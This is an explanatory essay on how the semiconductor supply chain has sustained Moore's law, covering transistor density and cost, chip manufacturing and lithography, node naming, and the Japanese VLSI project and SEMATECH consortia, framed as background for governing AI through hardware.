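# How the semiconductor supply chain has sustained Moore's law, and what that means for governing AI through hardware

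## What Moore's law says and how a chip is made

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a silicon chip doubles about every two years. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a thin piece of silicon with an electrical circuit on its surface. Most of the components are transistors, tiny switches that computers use to calculate and store data. Gordon Moore, then director of research at the Californian firm Fairchild Semiconductor, published the first version of the law in 1965 with a doubling every year, and revised this to every two years in 1975. The law began as a description of the industry rather than a law of nature, and it stayed true because companies came to use it as a timetable for their plans.

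### Count, density and cost

People use the name "Moore's law" for several quantities that need not move together. Moore counted components per chip, specifically the number at which each component costs least, which is usually below the most a factory could fit. As the lithography specialist Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, adding components makes each one cheaper until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Mollick (2006) traced the law's history and found that every later wording still counted transistors per chip, and only the doubling interval changed. The popular figure of 18 months comes from memory chips, whose capacity for years quadrupled every three years.

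Engineers often speak instead of transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, and economists of the cost per transistor. Two identities tie the three together:

transistors per chip = density × chip area

cost per transistor = cost of a square millimetre of working silicon ÷ density

The number of transistors on a chip can rise without any gain in density if chips get bigger. Even when density does rise, each transistor can become more expensive if the cost of silicon per unit area rises faster than transistors shrink. The economist Kenneth Flamm notes that a chip with four times as many components could in principle be the size of a pizza, and each component could cost more than before.

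For decades this did not happen, because the cost of a given area of finished silicon hardly moved. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) gives a stylised example in which new equipment cuts the smallest printable feature by 30 percent every three years, which halves the area of a component (0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5). A new chip with four times the components then needs twice the silicon, so each component costs half as much, a fall of 21 percent a year. Actual prices of memory chips and microprocessors fell faster, by about 30 percent a year from 1974 to 1995. For memory chips, Flamm attributes the difference to clever layout, which meant that the area of a chip grew about 1.4 times per generation instead of doubling. The price of 1,000 transistors fell from $150 in 1971 to three hundredths of a cent in 2015, according to figures from SEMI, the trade association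 of equipment and materials makers, reproduced in *SEMI recognizes equipment and materials makers' role in Moore's Law* (Nelson, 2015).

Cost is also where the law has weakened most. Mack estimated in 2015 that the cost of a given area of finished silicon had risen by about 10 percent a year for a decade. The area of a transistor was shrinking by about 25 percent a year, so transistors still got cheaper, but more slowly than before. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google told an engineering conference that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nm node (a node is a generation of manufacturing process) and had stayed flat since. Or-Bach, who publicised the talk, had predicted this in 2014, but he runs a company that develops an alternative to shrinking transistors, so he has a stake in the claim. Greg Yeric of the chip designer Arm had earlier noted, in a lecture that Cadence summarised,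 that all the graphs of rising cost came from a single consultancy's model. Shah's figures are harder to dismiss because they come from a large buyer of chips, but outsiders cannot check them against what manufacturers spend on a wafer.

People also use Moore's law loosely to describe how fast computers are. This version also held from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, because smaller transistors ran faster and used less power. Heat then became the limit on speed. According to Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, the processors behind the AI boom have gained much of their speed in other ways, such as more efficient methods of representing numbers.

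### From the Intel 4004 to Nvidia's Rubin

Over a long period, transistor count and density can grow by very different amounts, as two chips show. Intel introduced the 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, in November 1971. It had 2,300 transistors on a 12 mm² die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor*. Nvidia now sells its Rubin AI processor in volume, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported its first big quarter in November. According to Nvidia, a Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two joined dies, or 168 billion each. Each die is around 800 mm², according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026).

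The doubling time is the number of years elapsed divided by the number of doublings, and the number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the growth. Over 55 years that gives:

| | Intel 4004 (1971) | One Rubin die (2026) | Growth | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 2,300 | 168 billion | 73 million times | 26.1 | 2.1 years |
| Die area | 12 mm² | about 800 mm² | 67 times | 6.1 | 9.1 years |
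| Transistors per mm² | 192 | 210 million | 1.1 million times | 20.1 | 2.7 years |

About 20 of the 26 doublings in transistors per chip came from packing transistors more tightly, and 6 came from making the die larger. The larger dies account for the whole difference between the doubling time for transistors per chip, 2.1 years, and the doubling time for transistor density, 2.7 years.

The inputs are uncertain, but the doubling times barely depend on them. *The Intel 4004's 35th Anniversary* (Halfhill, 2006) counts 2,250 transistors in the 4004, and using that figure leaves the results unchanged to one decimal place. The area of the Rubin die is an outside estimate, but an error of 50 mm² either way would change the doubling time for density by only about a hundredth of a year. Nvidia's own figures for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, lead to the same results. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*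 (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives 208 billion transistors on two dies with a combined area of more than 1,600 mm², which again yields doubling times of 2.1 years for transistors per die and 2.7 years for density. The choice of chips matters more. The 4004 was small even for its day and a Rubin die is about as big as a die can be, so comparing them overstates how fast transistor counts have grown.

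Dies also cannot keep getting larger. A lithography tool, the machine that prints the circuit, exposes only a limited area at a time, which caps a die at about 858 mm², according to Readly (2024). Nvidia was already close to the cap in 2017 with its Volta generation, at 815 mm². Since then, the number of transistors on one die has only been able to grow about as fast as density, and density growth has slowed. Hopper, the 2022 generation, had 80 billion transistors on 814 mm², or 98 million per square millimetre. Rubin has 210 million per square millimetre, which implies a doubling time of a little over three and a half years. Soft Machines, working from the spacing of gates and wires, likewise finds that density doubled every 2.2 years between 1994 and 2002 and that its growth levelled off markedly by the 2-nm node. Rubin therefore uses two dies. If all 336 billion of its transistors are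 counted as one chip, the doubling time since 1971 is 2.0 years.

### How a chip is made

Engineers first describe in code what a chip's circuit should do. Design software then turns the code into a list of logic gates, places the gates and routes the wires between them. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) describes Occamy, a research processor whose designers used a program from the American firm Synopsys for these steps. GlobalFoundries then made the dies, which measure 73 mm² and have 13 layers of metal wiring. It is a foundry, a firm that makes chips to its customers' designs. Nvidia is a fabless firm, meaning it designs chips but owns no factory to make them. Its main foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Rubin. Intel, which still both designs and makes chips, is an integrated device manufacturer.

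The factory, or fab, buys its wafers from specialists such as Shin-Etsu of Japan. A wafer is a polished disc of very pure silicon, now usually 300 mm across for advanced chips. The fab builds the circuit on it layer by layer, repeating much the same cycle dozens of times. First, a deposition machine from a company such as Applied Materials lays a thin film over the whole wafer. The fab then coats the film with photoresist, a material that changes where light strikes it. A lithography tool projects the layer's pattern from a mask onto the resist, and a solvent washes the exposed parts away. An etching machine from a company such as Lam Research then removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. Between these steps, the fab heats the wafer, polishes it flat, and implants other elements that change how the silicon conducts. Inspection tools from firms such as KLA detect defects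 throughout the process, because a flaw in an early layer wastes all the work that follows.

Lithography has usually determined how fast chip features could shrink. The smallest image a lens can project is limited to 0.61 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in (McKenzie 2023). For deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and an aperture of 0.93, the limit is about 127 nm. Chipmakers have made features smaller than that with various techniques and, at the leading edge, by moving to extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet tools.

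A 300 mm wafer has room for about sixty dies of Rubin's size, but not all of them will work. The share that do is called the yield. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to have one. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With one such defect per 10 cm², the yield would be 93% for dies the size of Occamy's and 45% for dies the size of Rubin's. Designers of large chips therefore add spare blocks, so that a die with a flaw in one block can still be sold. Test machines, made by Advantest of Japan and others, sort the good dies from the bad.

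The last step is packaging, which for an ordinary chip means fixing the die to a base with electrical contacts and sealing it. Contractors such as ASE of Taiwan often do this work. An AI processor needs advanced packaging, which joins several dies and their memory into one working unit. *Hemlet*, a 2025 paper on chip design, gives two reasons for splitting a large die: small dies yield better, and the package can be larger than any single die a lithography tool could print. Splitting the die also loses some speed because, according to *Hemlet*, signals take longer to travel between dies than within one.

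TSMC also does this work for Rubin, using a process called CoWoS-L, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO says Rubin GPU is the company's 'most advanced' AI architecture*. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the two processor dies, each made of chips piled vertically so that data reaches the processor quickly. Park Ji-eun (2026), in a Korean report on Rubin shipments, names SK hynix and Samsung as suppliers of this memory. Specialist companies also make the board underneath, called a substrate, and NVIDIA (2026) announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates.

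### What a node name means

Chipmakers name each node after a length, such as 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm. Down to about 500 nm, according to SemiWiki, the name matched the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that turns the current on and off. During the 1990s gates began to shrink faster than the names, and Dataweek quotes the example of the 130-nm node, which had 70-nm gates. Later, gates became longer than the names implied. When Intel changed the shape of its transistors at the 22-nm node in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long and the upright fins that carry the current were 8 nm wide, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*. In the same article, Intel veteran Paolo Gargini says the number "had by then absolutely no meaning".

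Node names still fall by roughly 30 percent a step, because actually shrinking a transistor's dimensions by that much would halve its area. Makers in effect use a new name to announce another generation. At TSMC's 2-nm node, N2, neighbouring gates are 48 nm apart and neighbouring wires 22 nm apart, according to figures from the Belgian research centre imec in Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*. If each transistor were a square 2 nm on a side, 250 billion would fit in a square millimetre. N2's standard circuit blocks hold 313 million transistors per square millimetre, the density *ZettaLith* (2025) uses in its estimates.

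Process names are not comparable between firms either. Intel's 10 nm process is closer in density to what TSMC and Samsung call 7 nm, as All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* notes. Within one firm, a smaller number normally means a denser process, but determining which firm is ahead requires comparing measured density or the spacing of gates and wires.

People concerned with AI study this industry because advanced AI systems need very large numbers of such processors. Park calculates that Nvidia alone now ships about 72,000 Rubins a month. The processing power used to train and run AI, called compute, comes from a supply chain in which some steps have only one supplier. Some researchers and officials therefore want to govern AI through the chips, and how well that could work depends on how hard the supply chain is to copy.

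## 1958 to 1980: from an observation to a planning target

### The integrated circuit and its first customers

In the 1950s manufacturers made transistors separately, and workers wired them to other parts to build a circuit. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments made a whole circuit from one piece of semiconductor, but he still joined its parts with fine wires attached by hand. Jean Hoerni's planar process at Fairchild suited mass production. Workers grew a layer of silicon oxide over the wafer, opened windows in it, diffused other elements through them to form transistors, and left the rest of the oxide in place as protection. In 1959 Hoerni's colleague Robert Noyce proposed running metal lines over the insulating oxide to connect the transistors below. A fab could then print the wiring of every circuit on a wafer at once.

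The advantage soon showed in prices. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who were designing the guidance computer for NASA's Apollo moon missions, ordered samples from both firms. In April 1962 they bought 200 Fairchild circuits at $29.10 each, according to EEJournal. Fairchild filled such orders from stock within days, while Texas Instruments had yet to ship 64 hand-built circuits at $1,000 each.

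Few other customers would pay even Fairchild's price. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the first integrated circuits were slow, replaced only a handful of parts and cost many times more than separate transistors. Spacecraft and missiles justified the expense because they needed small, low-power circuits. The US Air Force cared most about reliability. *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command report from about 1965, says that the number of active electronic components in an aircraft rose twelvefold between the B-17 bomber and the B-58, and that complex equipment sometimes ran for only minutes between failures. Its foreword credits the "birth and explosive growth" of the technology to defence policy, Air Force management and the response of industry. The Air Force had a stronger claim to the growth than to the birth, because by the report's own account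 its planners had first backed a different idea, "molecular electronics", with Westinghouse, and the integrated circuit came out of existing semiconductor work.

Military and space orders mattered more than military research. Anna Slomovic, who studied the government's role in the industry, held two purchasing decisions responsible for large-scale production, as quoted in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018). In 1962 NASA chose Fairchild circuits for the Apollo computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose integrated circuits to guide its Minuteman II missile. Apollo needed 200,000 circuits, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*, and by 1965 Minuteman had become the museum's largest single consumer on record for the period. Other buyers followed quickly, as sales figures from the economist Richard Nelson show, which History of Computer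 Communications reproduces (in millions of dollars):

| | All shipments | To the US government | To other buyers | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Between 1964 and 1968, government purchases roughly tripled, while sales to everyone else grew more than thirtyfold. The government bought the product when it was too expensive for anyone else, and commercial buyers then paid for most of the expansion.

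### Moore's cost curve

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) argued to commercial buyers that integrated circuits would cost less than circuits built from separate components. Many engineers at the time wanted to design their own circuits and expected chip firms merely to supply transistors and diodes, as Moore recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech*.

Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper until defects ruin too many chips, and the simple yield model gives the same U-shaped cost curve. Suppose every chip costs the same amount P to make and there is, on average, one fatal defect for every n₀ components. The share of chips with n components that work is then e^(−n/n₀), so

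cost per working component = P ÷ (n × e^(−n/n₀))

This cost is lowest when n equals n₀, which Moore put at 50 in 1965. At that value, a component costs 2.2 times the minimum in a chip of 10 components and five times the minimum in a chip of 200.

Better manufacturing raises n₀, which makes larger circuits the cheapest per component. Moore estimated that the cheapest size was about ten components in 1962. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth of what it did in 1965. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, his long-range forecast came from a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964. The line showed the number of components doubling every year, and Moore extended it to 65,000 in 1975.

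The forecast depended on better yields, not smaller components. Moore calculated that 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch at the dimensions fabs already used, and Flamm stresses that finer printing played no role in this first version of the law. Moore saw no physical barrier to a yield of 100 percent. He wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed", provided that the savings justified it, so the original law was a forecast of what firms would find worth paying for.

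### The revision of 1975

In 1968 Moore and Noyce left Fairchild to found Intel. The *Los Angeles Times* counts nine doublings in the ten years to 1975, close to the ten Moore had forecast. In a 1975 conference paper, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore broke the growth down into its sources, starting from the first planar transistor of 1959, a single component.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
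|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100 | 6.6 |
| All three multiplied | about 65,000 | 16 |

Moore estimated the first two factors from the chips themselves and attributed the remainder to cleverness, meaning designers' success in wasting less of the chip on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components from each other. Because cleverness was calculated as a remainder, it also includes any errors in the other factors.

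Moore thought clever design was nearly exhausted as a source of growth. The 1975 point on his graph was a memory chip of 16,384 bits built from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which store data as packets of charge and pass them along a row of electrodes. Its storage array needed no contacts to individual components, and Moore expected clever design to add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone had supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore forecast a slightly slower pace of one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

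### Dennard's scaling rules

Finer lines would help only if very small transistors worked and did not overheat. In 1970 a group at IBM wanted to cut the typical dimensions of a circuit from 5 micrometres to 1. Dennard (1981) recalled that the voltage needed to switch a transistor dropped sharply once its two ends came within about 4 micrometres of each other. This happened because the zones around each end, which lack free charge carriers, had begun to merge, and the gate between the ends was losing control of the current.

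The group's answer, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974), was to change everything in proportion. Designers divide all dimensions and voltages by a factor k, and multiply by k the concentration of added elements in the silicon. The troublesome zones then shrink along with the transistor, and the electric field inside it keeps its strength. The effect on heat follows in three steps:

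- A circuit is 1/k as long and 1/k as wide, so k² as many fit in the same area.
- Voltage and current both fall to 1/k, so the power of each circuit, which is their product, falls to 1/k².
- Power per unit area is therefore k² × 1/k² = 1, the same as before.

The circuits also switch k times faster, because they have less charge to move. The group tested the rules with k = 5, comparing a standard transistor, which had a 5-micrometre channel and a gate insulator 100 nm thick, with a smaller one that had a 1-micrometre channel and a 20 nm insulator. When the researchers divided the scales for voltage and current by five, the measured curves of the two transistors nearly coincided. A chip designed with the smaller transistor could hold 25 times as many circuits and run five times faster on the same power. A typical step between generations has a k of about 1.4, which doubles density.

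Dale Critchlow, who managed the department, writes in *MOSFET Scaling* (Critchlow, 1999) that when Dennard presented the idea in 1972, people in the audience laughed at the proposal for a 20 nm insulator. Many engineers thought 100 nm was close to the practical limit. The 1974 paper also identified real limits. Thinner wires have more resistance, so signals on long wires do not speed up along with the transistors. The voltage swing needed to turn a transistor fully off does not shrink, so lowering the voltages lets more current leak through it. This leakage ended this kind of scaling in the mid-2000s.

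### Physics, demand and prophecy

Dennard's rules suggest an explanation of Moore's law that doesn't depend on firms treating it as a target. If shrinking transistors makes chips denser and faster without extra heat, and customers want such chips, firms will shrink transistors even if no one has predicted the trend.

The timing fits this poorly. The number of components had been doubling for more than a decade before the IBM group published its rules, and Moore attributed only 5 of the 16 doublings up to 1975 to finer lines. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) claims only that the rules were necessary but not sufficient, because chips would otherwise have become too hot. Even that is too strong for the early decades. Critchlow reports that chipmakers kept shrinking transistors for at least 15 years while leaving the supply at 5 volts, because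 their customers wanted new chips to work with the ones they already had. At constant voltage, power per unit area ideally rises by a factor of k³, or 2.7 for a k of 1.4. The industry coped for years by moving to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws almost no current except when it switches. Physics allowed engineers to keep shrinking transistors but did not set a two-year interval.

Demand does not explain the regularity either. Mollick found that in the late 1960s manufacturing improved faster than designers could make use of the improvements, and products fell well short of Moore's line. Moore's 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968 because he plotted only chips near the limit of what a fab could make. When Noyce reprinted the graph in *Science* in 1977, he left out that qualification, and the graph appeared to show an unbroken trend for all circuits.

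Mollick sees this as one case of a wider pattern, in which the law looked accurate because people kept changing what it meant. In 1965 it described the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. By 1975 it described the most complex chips on sale, and later the memory chips and processors that dominated the market. Moore's revised forecast was also partly wrong. CCD memories failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed them, so the slowdown he expected by 1980 arrived almost at once. He predicted the new growth rate correctly but overestimated the number of components. Mollick's evidence undermines the idea that a single prediction came true for decades, but the growth was real, since transistor counts doubled 26 times from the Intel 4004 to a Rubin die however the law is defined.

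The historian Christophe Lécuyer sees a strategy in what Mollick regards as a series of convenient revisions. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) draws on Moore's papers, speeches by Intel's Andrew Grove and interviews with people from the industry. Lécuyer concludes that Moore designed the law to push Fairchild and then Intel to develop new processes and products, to sell their chips, and to outcompete other firms. Intel could not keep the pace alone because it relied on other companies for materials and machines, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and later established formal roadmaps to coordinate it.

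The 1965 article supports the claim about selling, since it urged customers to buy what Fairchild made. The early evidence for planning is thinner. Moore told Mollick in 2005, speaking of the 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". He was recalling events from 30 years earlier, and describing the industry at large more than his own company, where Lécuyer's case is strongest. Still, the law could become a self-fulfilling prophecy only if people acted on it, and Mollick places that change around the early 1980s, when Japanese competition began to hurt firms that fell behind. There is good evidence that Moore used the law to persuade people before 1980, but little that rival firms built to its schedule.

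### The first independent equipment makers

Intel's reliance on other companies was fairly new. Chipmakers at first built their own tools, as Pillai notes in *The Emergence of Tools Suppliers in the Semiconductor Industry*. Specialist toolmakers appeared during the 1960s, and the Computer History Museum's *1967* lists several. Thermco made furnaces, Electroglas split off from Fairchild in 1961 to make wafer-testing equipment, and Kulicke & Soffa began selling machines to align masks in 1965. Applied Materials, founded in 1967 to supply deposition systems, also encouraged chipmakers to hand over the development of manufacturing technology.

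Pillai examines three influences on this change: market size, intellectual property protection, and how close toolmakers were to their customers. Market size must have mattered a good deal. An industry with sales of $4 million, as in 1962, could hardly support a separate company for each kind of machine, but one with sales of $312 million could. A specialist could also spread the cost of a design over many customers, whereas a chipmaker had only its own fabs to equip.

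In lithography, chipmakers also lacked the necessary skills. Fabs originally pressed the mask directly against the wafer, which damaged both. *The Near Impossibility of Making a Microchip* (1999) quotes engineers who recall that masks were useless after about ten exposures and that Texas Instruments bought them by the truckload. The resulting defects limited how complex a circuit could be, even in well-funded military programmes. In June 1967, according to the magazine *Invention & Technology*, the Air Force therefore gave a contract to Perkin-Elmer, a Connecticut maker of scientific and military optics, for a machine that would project the mask's image from a distance. The first design needed 16 lenses. Perkin-Elmer switched to mirrors, and in 1973 it introduced the Micralign, whose masks lasted at least 100,000 exposures.

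Yields rose from 10 or 20 percent to around 70 percent, according to the Chip History Center's *Perkin Elmer*. These figures are industry recollections, not controlled measurements, but a rough calculation shows why chipmakers bought the machine. If a wafer costs the same to process, going from 15 to 70 percent cuts the cost of a working chip to about a fifth. In the simple model of Moore's curve, it also means about a fifth as many defects, so the chip with the lowest cost per component has about five times as many components. That is more than two years of progress at one doubling a year.

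Intel reputedly helped Perkin-Elmer design the Micralign in secret, but word got out, and by the mid-1970s Perkin-Elmer was the industry's largest equipment supplier. A chipmaker that bought tools from a supplier gained the supplier's expertise but gave up some of its lead, because the supplier could sell the same machine to competitors.

It also had to wait when the tools were not ready. In 1978 Texas Instruments introduced the first 64-kilobit memory chip but could not raise production as planned, because lithography was not good enough. The Chip History Center's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history* calls this a rare time when Moore's law was on hold. The stepper solved the problem. It projects a reduced image onto a small part of the wafer, moves the wafer and repeats. IBM and Philips had tried and failed to build one in the early 1970s. GCA, a Massachusetts company that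 already made similar machines for producing masks, brought one to market in 1978. Perkin-Elmer responded too late and lost its lead.

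## 1976 to 1996: Japanese competition and publicly funded research consortia

### Japan's VLSI project

When GCA began selling its stepper in 1978, five of Japan's leading computer makers were halfway through a joint research project to match IBM's next generation of chips. The VLSI (very-large-scale integration) project ran from 1976 to 1980. Japan had fully opened its market to imported chips in 1974 under pressure from the US government, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. In 1975, rumours spread that IBM would launch a "future system", a computer built from much denser chips, by 1980.

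At first, nobody who would have to run the project wanted it. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983), which draws on interviews with participants and internal records, traces the idea of a shared laboratory to politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. The companies feared losing their independence, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) expected them to resist. The companies joined for the subsidy, then argued for half a year about where to put the laboratory.

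The five members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. Over four years they spent about ¥70 billion ($288 million), including about ¥30 billion in interest-free government loans. According to Sakakibara, the yearly budget was two or three times what the five could otherwise have spent on chip research. The chairman of Texas Instruments, however, said his company spent as much on its own.

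The five companies did their common research in one cooperative laboratory, in a wing of NEC's research centre in Kawasaki. Its manager, Yasuo Tarui, who came from a government laboratory, chose about 100 researchers by name and asked the companies to lend them. He credited part of the project's success to its choice of "fundamental and common" themes, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. Rivals could study why impurities spoil a silicon crystal, for example, without giving away product secrets. Two company groups did the applied work, with Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi in one and NEC and Toshiba in the other. Their laboratories were scattered and exchanged little information. Even with a shared building for common research, only 16 percent of more than 1,000 patent applications came from researchers of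 different companies working together.

The project worked mainly on lithography. It built three kinds of machine that draw circuits with an electron beam, in lines 1 micrometre wide or less, because its planners expected light to become too coarse for the job during the 1980s. They were wrong, because engineers kept refining optical tools, and the need for electron beams receded (Sigurdson, 2004, *VLSI Revisited*).

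The project still helped Japanese toolmakers. About fifty outside companies, including Canon, built experimental machines for the cooperative laboratory. They were paid suppliers with no right to the research results, but they had demanding customers close by. According to Sigurdson, some company insiders even argue that only the equipment makers benefited. GCA held about 90 percent of the world market for steppers until the early 1980s. Nikon introduced a stepper in 1980 and Canon followed in 1983, and the two came close to dominating the market. Imports fell from 70–80 percent of Japan's purchases of chipmaking equipment in the project's first years to about half in 1980.

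*Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) suggests that a former golden age was partly a matter of timing. Better lithography was worth more then than it would be later, because a memory fab's productivity depended heavily on its lithography tools and engineers could improve one process step without worrying much about the others.

### Japan's lead in memory chips

This mattered most for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers. Buyers could replace one maker's DRAM with another's, so price and reliability decided sales, and both depended on yield. At one point in the 1980s, Japanese firms supplied about 90 percent of the world's 256-kilobit DRAMs, according to Sigurdson. Their share of all chip sales rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988, according to METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI. Sigurdson gives 53 percent for 1989, and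 37 percent for US firms.

METI attributes this rise to the VLSI project, but the evidence is mostly that the rise came after the project. The state-owned telephone company NTT ran its own chip projects at the same time. Japanese chipmakers were also divisions of large electrical companies, which could use profits from their other businesses to build fabs when chip prices fell. METI estimates that subsidies were at most 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the participants' sales between 1973 and 1984, compared with 1.3 to 4.1 percent for Chinese chip companies between 2009 and 2017. The project probably sped up an advance that these firms had the money and skill to make anyway. Its planners also neglected microprocessors and software.

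### The 1986 agreement and the founding of SEMATECH

Intel gave up DRAM in 1985, and most other US makers left the business around the same time. The US government responded first through trade policy. In an agreement of September 1986, Japan promised to stop its firms from selling chips abroad below cost, and the US Department of Commerce calculated a minimum price for each Japanese maker. A side letter stated an expectation that foreign firms would win 20 percent of Japan's chip market within five years. In April 1987 the Reagan administration judged that Japan had not complied and put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese electronics. The price floors came too late for the US firms that had already stopped making DRAM. They also raised costs for US computer makers and protected the profits of Japanese producers and new competitors in Korea.

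The second response was a research consortium. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the decline of US chipmakers could threaten national security. Fourteen firms, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Motorola, formed SEMATECH (from "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), and the Defense Department agreed to pay half the cost. Each member owed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff. Small firms such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year at SEMATECH's laboratory in Austin, Texas.

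Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, put the total for 1987 to 1996 at about $850 million from members and the same from the government. Their budget figures show that SEMATECH was much the larger consortium, and that both went on after public money ended:

| | Years with public money | Budget per year | Public share | Budget per year afterwards |
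|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project | 1976–1979 | $70 million | 40% | $40 million (1980–1986) |
| SEMATECH | 1988–1996 | $180–200 million | 50% | $160 million (1997–1998) |

SEMATECH's planners first wanted members to develop manufacturing processes together. They started from an AT&T process with 0.8-micrometre features and aimed to reach 0.35 micrometres by 1993. Spencer and Seidel, who both worked at SEMATECH, report in *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004) that it met the target at the end of that year. By then, joint process development was no longer its main business. Members competed on their processes and did not want to show them to each other, so in its second year SEMATECH began to move towards joint projects with US makers of equipment and materials. All members needed better machines, and they could help suppliers build them without revealing secrets to each other.

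SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million, out of a budget of $233 million, in 1991. Suppliers worried that their own secrets would leak to competitors in the shared laboratory, so SEMATECH moved most of this work to the suppliers' plants. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that an organisation they had joined to develop processes was now giving grants to equipment companies. SEMATECH had at first made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members the machines it had helped develop. It dropped this rule in late 1991 after protests from non-members and from suppliers, who wanted as many customers as they could get.

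GCA, which SEMATECH supported with development contracts, was the clearest failure. Its engineers produced a competitive new stepper, but chipmakers had already built their processes around Nikon and Canon machines. Switching would have meant requalifying a production line to use machines from a company that might not survive. SEMATECH could not make its members buy the stepper, and GCA received too few orders. Its owner, General Signal, closed it in 1993.

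### What SEMATECH's members gained

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, set out two ways SEMATECH could have affected its members' research spending. Firms tend to underinvest in research that also helps their rivals, and a consortium could commit them to doing more of it. Members' research spending should then rise, by at most the 1 percent of sales they paid in dues. Alternatively, members could pool work that each would otherwise have done alone, and spending should fall.

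A simple version of their model shows how large the fall could be. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government doubles the total. Each member then has access to research worth 28 times its own dues. If a dollar of joint research replaces θ dollars of a member's own, then

fall in the member's total research spending, as a percentage of sales = 28θ − 1

The member saves money once θ exceeds about 0.036, so joint research can be far less useful to a firm than the firm's own research and still save it money.

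Irwin and Klenow then compared research spending between 1970 and 1993 at 71 US firms, six of them SEMATECH members. Their regressions adjusted for each firm's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide changes in each year. Membership was associated with a drop in research spending of 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. Members had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a drop of 1.4 percent, the middle of that range, would be about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of research spending by all the firms in the sample. In the simple model, θ would be about 0.09. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had mainly shared costs, and that sharing does not justify a subsidy because firms profit from it without one. Their results for investment and productivity were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

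The estimate is weaker than it looks. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. Two sets of columns in the published table were swapped, and one estimate printed as a fall of 1.04 points came out at 0.01. They found the fall of about 1.5 points only when they weighted large firms more heavily than small ones. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips. When they kept only comparable companies, the weighted estimates still showed a fall, but adding 46 firms and five years of data made the results less stable rather than more precise.

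Flamm and Wang also dispute the conclusion about subsidies, and on this point they are right. Two companies might each find a project too expensive unless they share its early stages, so sharing can lead to research that neither would have done alone. Lower spending therefore can't show whether the public money was well spent. The $300 million is best read as a rough estimate of what a few large members saved.

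Link, Teece and Finan instead calculated member companies' internal rate of return on a sample of projects completed by April 1993, according to Flamm and Wang. This measure compares what members paid with what they gained and leaves out gains and losses to everyone else, so a high return could justify the members' dues but not the government's half of the funding. Irwin and Klenow report that Intel estimated it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and efficiency, in return for about $17 million a year.

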